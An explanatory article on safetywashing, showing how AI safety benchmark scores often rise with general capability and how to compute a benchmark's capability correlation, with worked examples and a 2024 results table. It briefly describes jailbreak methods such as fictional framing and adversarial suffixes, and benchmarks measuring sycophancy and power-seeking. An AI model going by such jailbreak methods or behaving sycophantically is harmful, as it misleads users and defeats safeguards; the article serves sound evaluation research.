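# Choosing safety benchmarks that do not merely track general AI capability

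## How a more capable model can look safer than it is

A safety benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare how safely AI models behave. Some check whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and others check whether it refuses to help with a crime. Many safety scores go up when a developer just makes the model larger and trains it on more data. The score then reflects general capability, the common factor behind a model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills. Developers publish safety scores when they release a model, and readers tend to assume that a higher score means a safer model, so a company can report a gain in safety without having done any safety work.

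### Models, benchmarks and red teams

A benchmark consists of a dataset, usually a list of questions or tasks, and a rule for scoring the model's output. Most benchmarks reward skill, but safety benchmarks also involve a judgement about harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, yet an assessor may rate GPT-5 less safe because it can produce harmful material, such as a weapon design, that GPT-2 could not.

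Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it, they feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but does not consistently answer questions or decline them. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and feedback on its answers. If they train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, the result is a chat model. Much of what a company would call safety training happens in post-training, so a company can scale up pre-training without changing its safety training.

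A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a model to find out whether it will misbehave. An attacker might present a request for bomb-making instructions as a scene in a novel, or add a string of odd characters that a search program has found to weaken refusals. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. If 30 of 200 attempts work, the rate is 15 percent. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported such a rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers routinely use the rate to argue that one system is safer than another or that a new safeguard has worked. The rate depends on who judges the answers and how many tries the attackers get, so two teams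 can report different rates for the same model.

On most safety tests a higher score indicates a safer model, but a lower attack success rate does. Comparing them requires subtracting the attack success rate from 100 percent, so that 15 percent success becomes 85 percent resistance and a higher number always indicates a safer model.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At +1 they rise together, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and near 0 they show no consistent relation. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. This suits benchmarks well, because scores bunch up near the top once a test has become easy. If five models are ranked by capability and again by their score on a safety test, the rank correlation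 is +1 when the two orders match, +0.9 when only the third and fourth models are swapped, and −1 when the order is reversed.

A correlation between capability and safety scores describes the set of models used to compute it. It does not show that capability causes safety, or how safe any one model is.

Scores on different AI benchmarks are highly correlated. In *benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. The median falls only from 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category to 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a somewhat stronger pattern on a leaderboard from July 2026, which covered 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and twelve benchmarks, some of which imitate paid professional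 work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". On the deep account, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises all the scores. On the contingent account, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Both accounts would produce similar benchmark scores. Slight evidence favours the contingent one. Once the analysis removes the main dimension in the scores, a weaker one, of borderline statistical significance, picks out Anthropic's Claude models, which did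 well at carrying out tasks with software tools and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic seems to have concentrated on the tool-based tasks.

Comparing models released years apart adds to the effect. The newer ones are better at nearly everything, so the models rank in the same order on almost any test.

A safety benchmark can easily end up tracking general capability. If a model needs knowledge or careful reading to score well on it, scores will rise as models' knowledge and reading improve, whatever the benchmark's makers intended to measure. The benchmark's capability correlation measures how far this has happened. It is the rank correlation, across a panel of models, between their safety scores and a capability score that summarizes each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks.

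### An invented launch

Suppose a developer has a chat model, A, and trains a larger one, B, on twice as much text. Both models get the same safety training, with the same examples of refusals and the same feedback about honesty. On a truthfulness quiz of 100 multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions, A answers 58 correctly and B answers 71. In its launch post, the developer reports both scores and calls B its safest model yet.

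According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), major AI companies often present safety benchmark results at a model's release as signs of safety progress. Growth in parameters or computing power can be mistaken for such progress.

The claim is partly true. B repeats fewer misconceptions, and a person who asks it about a medical myth is less likely to come away with a wrong answer. Nobody has faked anything, and B causes less harm if the harm we mean is unintentional errors on questions like these.

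The word "safest" is misleading in several ways, though. First, it suggests that the company did something for safety. Suppose that other developers' chat models of B's capability, with ordinary safety training, score about 70 on the quiz. Then 12 of the 13 points would be expected from a model that capable, and the remaining point is well within chance variation on a quiz of 100 questions.

The quiz also covers only part of truthfulness. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) splits truthfulness into accuracy (getting the facts right), calibration (having confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty (asserting only what one believes to be true). B may have improved only in accuracy. It may be just as likely as A to flatter a user with a false answer when it could give the correct one, and a multiple-choice quiz on misconceptions would not reveal that.

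Improvement on one property also doesn't show that B is safer overall. The extra text that taught B about vaccines probably taught it about pathogens too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if used maliciously. B may therefore pose a higher total risk than A, and the launch post contains no evidence either way. A fair version of the post would report that B answers 13 more questions correctly than A, that models of similar capability score about 70, and that the company did not change its safety training.

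Users benefit from fewer false answers whatever the cause, but the cause matters for deciding where safety work should go next. If a problem shrinks as models become more capable, developers will reduce it in the ordinary course of business. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers would do better to spend their time on the problems that remain or grow.

### Two terms and their history

*Safetywashing* is presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. *Differential safety progress* is improvement in safety beyond what the gain in capability alone would produce. In the invented launch, the differential progress is 71 minus 70, which is too small to detect.

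The older of the two ideas goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which argued that a ban on a commercially attractive technology will usually fail, but that societies can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. The resulting policy, which Bostrom called differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines and sensors ahead of biological weapons. A development that helps attack and defence equally counts as neutral for security. The essay does not apply the idea within AI. It lists superintelligence, despite its dangers, among the technologies worth hastening, because superintelligence could help against other risks.

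Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to AI research. They argued that intelligence can help or harm safety, since a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent need not be honest or kind. Raising a safety score by making the model more intelligent therefore has a side effect of uncertain value, which they call a capabilities externality. They asked researchers to measure how every new safety method affects both the safety goal and general capability, and to show that safety improves by more than it would have by default. Their example was anomaly detection in image classifiers, the ability to notice an input unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary classifiers get better at it as their accuracy rises, but some methods improved it without a substantial rise in accuracy.

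The word "safetywashing" came into written use at about the same time. Adam Scholl's post *Safetywashing* (2022) proposed it by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron spends little to maintain and a lot to advertise. The AI example was a company that set out to train models to operate every software interface and described this as the safest path to general intelligence. Scholl may not have coined the word, since a commenter on the post recalled hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

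Scholl uses "safetywashing" for any project that looks more helpful to safety than it is, but readers can only argue about whether a given project fits. Ren and colleagues offered a way to measure it. They ran several dozen language models on a set of safety benchmarks, computed how closely the scores followed general capability, and found that about half of the benchmarks followed it closely. They compare AI with computer engineering, where people can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as closely linked as capability and safety are in AI, a speed-up alone could pass for security research.

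Safety and capability are entangled, but they are not identical. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, reports that models with similar scores on two knowledge tests differ in safety from one organisation to another, so there is something other than capability to measure.

### Why capability gains acquire a safety label

Ren and colleagues name three causes. The first, which they call safety by association, is that readers by default treat a paper from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research, even if they would have considered the same work ordinary capabilities research under other names. The second is public relations. A company facing public pressure or regulatory scrutiny benefits from reporting scores that make its development look responsible, and scores on a benchmark that tracks capability will improve with every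 new model. The third is grant applications. Where funders want to pay for safety, researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety research even when it mostly advances capabilities.

Ren and colleagues do not measure how much each incentive contributes, but this explanation is plausible, partly because it requires little bad faith. A researcher can sincerely believe that a more accurate model is safer, and the benchmark results will seem to confirm it.

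### Benchmarks to improve on and benchmarks that raise an alarm

Not every good safety benchmark needs a capability correlation near zero. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanies their paper, Ren and colleagues separate "hill-climbing" benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to raise, from "diagnostic" ones, which measure whether a model has reached some threshold of capability. Their analysis concerns only the hill-climbing benchmarks.

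Suppose a company has promised to tighten security once a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and it tests each new model on laboratory troubleshooting to check for that ability. Results on this test will follow general capability closely, and they should, because the danger grows with capability. If the test is scored so that higher means safer, its correlation with capability will be strongly negative. Someone who insisted on a correlation near zero would reject the test and lose the warning. The correlation isn't a sign of safetywashing here, because no one is claiming credit for the score.

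Researchers compete to raise their scores on a hill-climbing benchmark, and funders and customers treat higher scores as progress. If capability alone raises the score, making a model more capable is the easiest way to win. A low correlation with capability is therefore useful in this kind of benchmark, because a higher score is then more likely to reflect something other than a more capable model.

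The distinction depends more on how a benchmark is used than on its questions. A regulator could treat high scores on a set of hazardous biology questions as a warning, while a research team uses the same set to measure how well a method removes such knowledge from a model. A benchmark's creators cannot determine in advance how others will use it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose context already supplies the answer, which serve only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented higher performance on the comparison questions as a safety result.

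## Computing a benchmark's capability correlation

Ren and colleagues compute a benchmark's capability correlation in a few steps, and the arithmetic takes a computer seconds. Choosing the models and the capability tests requires judgement.

### From a table of scores to one correlation

An analyst who wants to repeat the calculation takes these steps:

1. Choose a panel of models and a set of capability benchmarks. Run every model on every benchmark and enter the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
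2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. If the panel averages 60 on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scored 75 gets 1.5.
3. Find the table's first principal component. This is a list of weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. Of all such lists, it is the one that spreads the models' weighted totals most widely.
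4. Multiply each model's standardised scores by the weights and add them up. The total is the model's capability score.
5. Run the same models on the safety benchmark and turn the scores round where necessary, so that higher always means safer. An attack success rate becomes a rate of failed attacks.
6. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores.

In symbols, if zᵢⱼ is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight of benchmark j, then with m benchmarks

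capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + wₘzᵢₘ

The weights are larger for benchmarks that rank the models much as the other benchmarks do. In the conference version of their paper, Ren and colleagues compute the rank correlation between every pair of capability benchmarks, arrange the results in a square matrix, and use the matrix's leading eigenvector as the weights. They prefer rank correlations because a few extreme scores can distort ordinary correlations in a large and mixed collection. Multiplying the matrix by an eigenvector gives the same vector scaled by a constant, the eigenvalue. The leading eigenvalue divided by the number of benchmarks is the share of the variance in ranks that the first principal component explains. The sign of the weights is arbitrary, so the analyst has to check that strong models get high scores and flip the sign if they don't.

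Ren and colleagues used twelve capability benchmarks. Four test common sense (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and COPA), two test school science and logic (ARC Challenge and LogiQA), two test medical and general knowledge (MedQA and MMLU), and two test mathematics (GSM8K and MATH). LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and BBH is a mixture of hard reasoning tasks. The researchers studied 26 chat models and 27 base models, all with openly available weights, and analysed the two groups separately because post-training can change how a safety property correlates with capability. The first principal component explained 70.8 percent of the variance in benchmark scores among the chat models and 78.3 percent among the base models.

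A capability score of zero is the panel's average. If all twelve benchmarks had equal weights, a model one standard deviation above average on each would score about 3.5. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. Larger models did not always score higher. Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, while Qwen-1.5 72B Chat, which is nine times as large, scored 0.76. Scores are comparable only within the same panel, because adding or removing models changes the means, standard deviations and weights.

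### Why one component explains so much

Seventy percent sounds like a discovery about intelligence in machines, but it follows almost directly from the fact that the benchmarks correlate. Suppose that each of m benchmarks correlates with every other at r. After standardising, each column has a variance of 1, so the total variance is m. Now give each benchmark the same weight, 1/√m. The variance of a sum consists of the m separate variances plus a covariance of r for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m, because of the weights, leaves 1 + (m − 1)r. The component's share of the total is therefore

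share = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks for chat models. With twelve benchmarks, the formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, so the first principal component should explain about 70 percent of the variance. They observed 70.8 percent. If the twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, the share would be 1/12, or about 8 percent. For the base models, a share of 78.3 percent corresponds to a mean correlation of about 0.76.

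The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.675 give a share of 0.84, while a very large number of benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.675 give a share close to 0.675. A study that reports a higher share than Ren and colleagues did may just have used fewer benchmarks.

### Six models by hand

This example uses six invented models, M1 to M6, in order of capability. They take two invented safety tests, an ethics quiz and a pressure test. The pressure test checks whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disputes it. In each column, rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 6 is the highest.

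| Model | Capability rank | Quiz rank | Squared difference | Pressure-test rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| M2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| M4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| M5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| M6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 32 |

When no two models tie, Spearman's correlation for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

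For six models the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210, so the capability correlation is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94 for the quiz and 1 − 192/210 = 0.09 for the pressure test. Two unrelated rankings of six models give a sum of squared rank differences of 35 on average, so the pressure test's sum of 32 is close to what chance would produce. If models tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and the analyst computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks instead of using the shortcut.

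A developer who replaced M3 with the more capable M6 would move up two places on the quiz and down three on the pressure test. The developer could use the quiz, but not the pressure test, to present the new model's extra capability as a gain in safety.

### What counts as high or low

Ren and colleagues call a capability correlation low if it is below 0.40. This cutoff is a reasonable convention. At 0.40, capability accounts for 0.40², or 16 percent, of the variance in the safety ranks. A benchmark at 0.42 is not meaningfully different from one at 0.38. Strongly negative correlations also fall below the cutoff, but a correlation of −0.80 indicates a property that gets steadily worse as models become more capable.

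They offer two comparisons for judging what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing, correlate at 0.815. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 0.675 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.143. They conclude that a safety benchmark with a similarly high capability correlation is not very distinct from capability.

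However, 0.675 is too low a standard for judging a capability correlation. It is a correlation between single tests, whereas a capability correlation compares one test with a composite of twelve, in which the peculiarities of single tests partly cancel out. If a thirteenth capability benchmark correlated with each of the twelve at r = 0.675, its correlation with their equally weighted sum would be 12r/√(12(1 + 11r)), or 0.81. An ordinary new capability test should therefore have a capability correlation of about 0.81, and a safety benchmark at 0.675 tracks capability a little less closely. The twelve tests' own correlations with the chat models' capability score range from 0.615 (MATH) to 0.897 (MedQA), but these are somewhat inflated because each test is part of the score.

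This overlap matters when an analyst decides what counts as a capability test. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was one of fourteen capability benchmarks in the conference version of the study. In the longer version, Ren and colleagues removed it from the capability score and examined it as a safety benchmark, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. An analyst has to leave the benchmark being examined out of the capability score, or it will partly correlate with itself.

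### Correlation, slope and spread

A rank correlation shows how consistently safety scores rise with capability but not by how much. Suppose that six models score between 40 and 90 on one honesty test and between 97.0 and 98.5 on another. Both tests rank the models in nearly the order of their capability, with a correlation of 0.94. A company that releases a stronger model can advertise a large gain on the first test but a gain of at most 1.5 points on the second.

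Ren and colleagues write in a diagram caption that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when both its correlation and its slope are high. The slope is that of the best-fit straight line through safety scores plotted against capability scores. They report that for TruthfulQA, a quiz on common misconceptions, this line is about a quarter steeper for chat models than for base models.

In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader objected that slope is a confusing thing to pair with correlation. For a fitted line,

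slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

so anyone who knows the correlation learns nothing further from the slope except how widely the scores spread. (This holds for the ordinary correlation, and only roughly for a rank correlation.) The reader suggested reporting the spread directly, or else the slope alone, since what makes a metric useful for safetywashing is that it goes up a lot when capability does. One of the paper's authors replied that the team had concentrated on correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks, and agreed that the spread of scores describes the point more naturally. If models of very different capability all get similar scores on a benchmark, then work aimed at safety will probably produce larger gains than added capability would, and those gains will stand out. The author thought this usually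 true, but not always.

Models can get similar scores for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's resistance to safetywashing. On MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, most of the models that Ren and colleagues ran scored close to 100 percent. The test is too easy, so even a good safety method could not raise those scores much. Scores also varied little between models on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful conduct in text adventure games, although the models had not reached the best possible score. An analyst should therefore publish the lowest and highest scores next to the correlation.

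Another weakness of slopes is that they treat every one-point step on a capability score as an equal improvement. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a step from 1 to 2 may be a larger or smaller improvement than a step from 3 to 4. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the models.

### Taking capability out of two scores

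Two safety benchmarks may agree with each other only because both follow capability. A partial correlation checks for this, by measuring how closely two scores agree after the part that capability explains has gone from both. *Safety, or Just Capability?* computes it on ranks:

1. Rank the models on capability and on each of the two tests, giving tied models their average rank.
2. For each test, fit a straight line that predicts a model's rank from its capability rank.
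3. Subtract the predicted rank from the actual one. The remainder shows how much better or worse the model did than its capability would suggest.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of remainders.

When there are no ties, the line's slope equals the rank correlation. For the same six invented models, the slope is 0.943 and the line passes through the middle rank, 3.5, on both axes. The line therefore predicts a quiz rank of 3.5 + 0.943 × (3 − 3.5) = 3.03 for M3. M3's actual quiz rank is 4, so its residual is +0.97.

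| Model | Quiz: predicted rank | Quiz: remainder | Pressure test: predicted rank | Pressure test: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1.14 | −0.14 | 3.29 | +0.71 |
| M2 | 2.09 | −0.09 | 3.37 | −2.37 |
| M3 | 3.03 | +0.97 | 3.46 | +2.54 |
| M4 | 3.97 | −0.97 | 3.54 | −1.54 |
| M5 | 4.91 | +0.09 | 3.63 | +1.37 |
| M6 | 5.86 | +0.14 | 3.71 | −0.71 |

The quiz and the pressure test correlate at 0.31 before the adjustment, and their remainders correlate at 0.60. (Some statistics packages use an ordinary correlation in the last step, which here gives 0.70.) The increase is weak evidence that the tests share a safety property that differences in capability had masked, because partial correlations depend mostly on noise when a test follows capability as closely as the quiz does. Almost everything left over on the quiz comes from M3 and M4, whose quiz ranks are the reverse of their capability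 ranks, and a single question might have decided which of them scored higher. If they had finished in order of capability, every remainder on the quiz would be zero and there would be nothing to correlate.

A partial correlation adjusts only for the abilities that the capability measure captures. If the measure covers knowledge but not planning, scores on two tests that both depend on planning will still be correlated after the adjustment.

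### Weighted component or plain average

Another reader of the same post asked why one would use a principal component instead of an average. The author answered that an average is also a weighted sum, but with equal weights, while the principal component gives more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish the models. Still, the author suspected that averages would give very similar results.

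With equal weights, the formula for the component's share is exact even when the pairwise correlations differ, as long as r is their mean. Based on the published figures, equal weights would have captured about 70.2 percent of the variance among the chat models, compared with 70.8 percent for the best possible weights. For benchmarks as closely related as these, an analyst can average the standardised scores instead, which is easier to explain and to check.

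The principal component works better than an average when some of the benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. Suppose that ten models all score between 99.0 and 99.8 percent on a test of 500 questions. Their scores differ by at most four questions, and much of that difference is luck. Standardising the scores still makes this spread count as much as a spread of forty points on a harder test. An average includes this noise at full weight, but a principal component gives it less weight because noise does not correlate with scores on the other benchmarks.

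### Tests that recent models have outgrown

Four of the twelve benchmarks can no longer rank the leading models of 2026. Ren and colleagues report in an appendix that GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, scored 100 percent on COPA, 95.8 on PIQA, 94.4 on ARC Challenge and 91.5 on HellaSwag. It also scored above 80 percent on WinoGrande, MMLU, MedQA and MATH, so two years later most of these leave little room for improvement either. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can put the highest realistic score below 100 percent, so a benchmark may stop separating models sooner than its scores suggest.

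An analyst with a panel of current models has to replace most of the original tests with harder ones and compute new weights. The panel will probably include closed models, which customers can query but not download, and these further limit which tests can be used. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis because some of their tests need the probability that a model assigns to each answer, which companies often do not provide. To include GPT-4o, they had to drop BBH and LAMBADA from the capability score.

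Testing conditions also matter. GPT-4o scored 68.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 82.9 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. A model that can solve the harder problems can surely solve the easier ones, so the most likely explanation is that the scoring program failed to recognise some correct answers because of how the model wrote them. If this fault affects only some of the models in a panel, their capability ranks will be wrong, and so will every correlation that depends on them.

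### Two tests, or many tests on one scale

*Safety, or Just Capability?* uses a much smaller composite, the mean of the standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. Its authors ran both tests themselves under one protocol instead of relying on developers' published figures. Every model answered the same 500 MMLU questions and all 198 questions in GPQA's hardest subset. Using only two tests makes it practical to run them on every new model, but the results depend heavily on which two are chosen. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, one measure of accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU and at 0.49 with GPQA.

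At the other extreme are scales that join dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that

score of a model on a benchmark = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the formula predicts 31 percent for GPT-4 and 79 percent for GPT-5.

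The main advantage of this method is that it works with missing scores. Principal component analysis in its basic form needs every model's score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or fewer than one in five. They could still compare an old model with a new one that shared no benchmarks with it, as long as other models' scores linked the benchmarks each had taken. Saturated benchmarks do little to distort the estimates, because the curve is flat near the top and a score of 99 percent is compatible with a wide range of capabilities.

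The scale reduces capability to one number, so it misses the uneven profile of the Claude models. Some of them did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues also warn that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that many of its scores come from outside sources with differing test conditions. A safety benchmark that depends on a skill outside the collection could correlate weakly with the scale and still measure capability.

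Epoch AI, where some of the paper's authors work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the easiest choice for an analyst whose models all appear in it. The index's margins of error are wide enough to affect rankings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Leading models often score within a few points of one another, so their order can easily change. This is less of a problem for a panel that also includes much weaker models.

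Capability indices do not always agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four of them and found strong evidence of a recent acceleration in three. A disagreement about the size of recent gains would change a slope, but it would change a rank correlation only if it also changed the order of the models.

### Training compute

Some analysts skip capability tests altogether and rank models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training them. A common estimate is

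training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Ren and colleagues computed a second correlation for each safety benchmark with compute in place of the capability score. For their panel it hardly mattered which they used, since compute and capability score correlated at 0.965 among the base models. They had compute estimates for only 21 of the 26 chat models, however.

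Compute has become a weaker proxy for capability since then, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, although their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. At the central estimate, a model released two years after another would need a thirty-sixth of the compute to match it. In a panel that spans several years, ranking models by compute can therefore give a quite different order from ranking them by capability.

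Another reason is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from feedback on the results. The usual formula counts the text used in pre-training and misses what this later stage adds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is a good guide to a model's strength just after pre-training, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives examples that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out in a table. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than the company's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on the index (137 against 149).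 Each company also measures loss with its own code, so loss cannot be used to rank models from different companies.

These examples concern loss rather than compute, for which outsiders often have no exact figures. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less, and adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter pointed out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more. An upper limit doesn't show which models used more compute than others, so outsiders have to rely on estimates to rank them.

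Compute is still a useful measure of capability for older open models with published sizes and training data, and for families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Little else varies within such a family, so compute ranks its models clearly by capability.

### Capability measures for agents

The capability measure should match the kind of task in the safety benchmark. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues replaced the twelve language tests with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The same applies to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

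An agent can appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* scores their safety as one minus the share of each task's criteria that the agent meets. An agent therefore gets a high score if it refuses, but also if it tries to comply and can't use the tools. Among the 18 models that completed three of the audit's benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, and one of the lowest GPQA scores. Its safety score doesn't show whether it often refused the tasks or often failed at them.

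Adjusting for knowledge does not fully solve the problem, because knowing facts differs from being able to use tools or plan. Across 20 models, the audit's composite of MMLU and GPQA correlated at 0.60 with success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, an ordinary test of agents. That leaves 64 percent of the variance in ranks unexplained. An agent-safety benchmark could have a correlation near zero with the composite and still depend heavily on skill with tools.

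A broad capability scale may work better than a knowledge test. Ho and colleagues compared models' values on their scale with time horizons, which express an agent's ability as the time a skilled person needs for the tasks it can complete. The scale explained 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75 percent for GPQA alone and a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. Although SWE-bench Verified tests agents, using it to predict time horizons was worse than using no benchmark at all. A single agentic benchmark is therefore not a safe substitute for a measure of general agentic capability.

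Time horizons come from METR, which tests what AI agents can do and now also publishes its own capability index. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. For a single safety benchmark, an analyst can often measure capability more directly by giving the agents harmless tasks that need the same tools and about the same number of steps. For example, if an agent books a flight competently but will not use the same tools to buy a stolen passport, this shows that it could have done the harmful task, whereas failing at both shows only that it cannot use the tools.

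## Which safety benchmarks follow capability and which do not

In 2024 Ren and colleagues published correlations between general capability and scores on dozens of safety tests, the largest such collection at the time. The models they tested, such as Llama-3 and Qwen-1.5, are now well behind the frontier, so the figures are best treated as historical. Later studies have used newer models but covered fewer tests, mostly of agents and of resistance to attack.

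### The 2024 results

A positive figure in this table means that more capable models scored as safer. A dash means that the researchers reported no overall figure for base models.

| Area | Test | What the model has to do | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | Answer 80 questions with follow-ups, which another model grades | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | Win votes from users who compare two anonymous answers | – | 0.62 |
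| Ethical knowledge | ETHICS | Judge everyday situations by common moral norms | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Pick the true answer over a popular misconception | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | Answer questions about a long passage | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Altered or tricky text | ANLI | Draw the right inference from sentences written to fool earlier models | 0.75 | 0.82 |
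| Altered or tricky text | AdvGLUE | Do ordinary language tasks despite typos, paraphrases and stray sentences | – | 0.66 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | Make the same decision whatever a person's age, gender or race | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Show no preference for stereotyped sentences | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid guessing from a stereotype when the context leaves the answer open | 0.31 | −0.37 |
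| Calibration | Calibration error on MMLU | State confidence that matches how often it is right | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Rule-following | RuLES Red Team | Keep to a rule while the user tries to get round it | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, computer-generated suffixes | Refuse a harmful request with a disruptive string attached | −0.62 | −0.28 |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, human-written prompts | Refuse a harmful request in a disguise that people devised | −0.79 | −0.31 |
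| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, model-written prompts | Refuse a harmful request in a disguise that another model devised | −0.79 | −0.43 |
| Power-seeking | MACHIAVELLI | Play text adventures without seeking power | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Model-written questions | Avoid repeating the answer the user would like | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP | Lack knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.91 | −0.89 |

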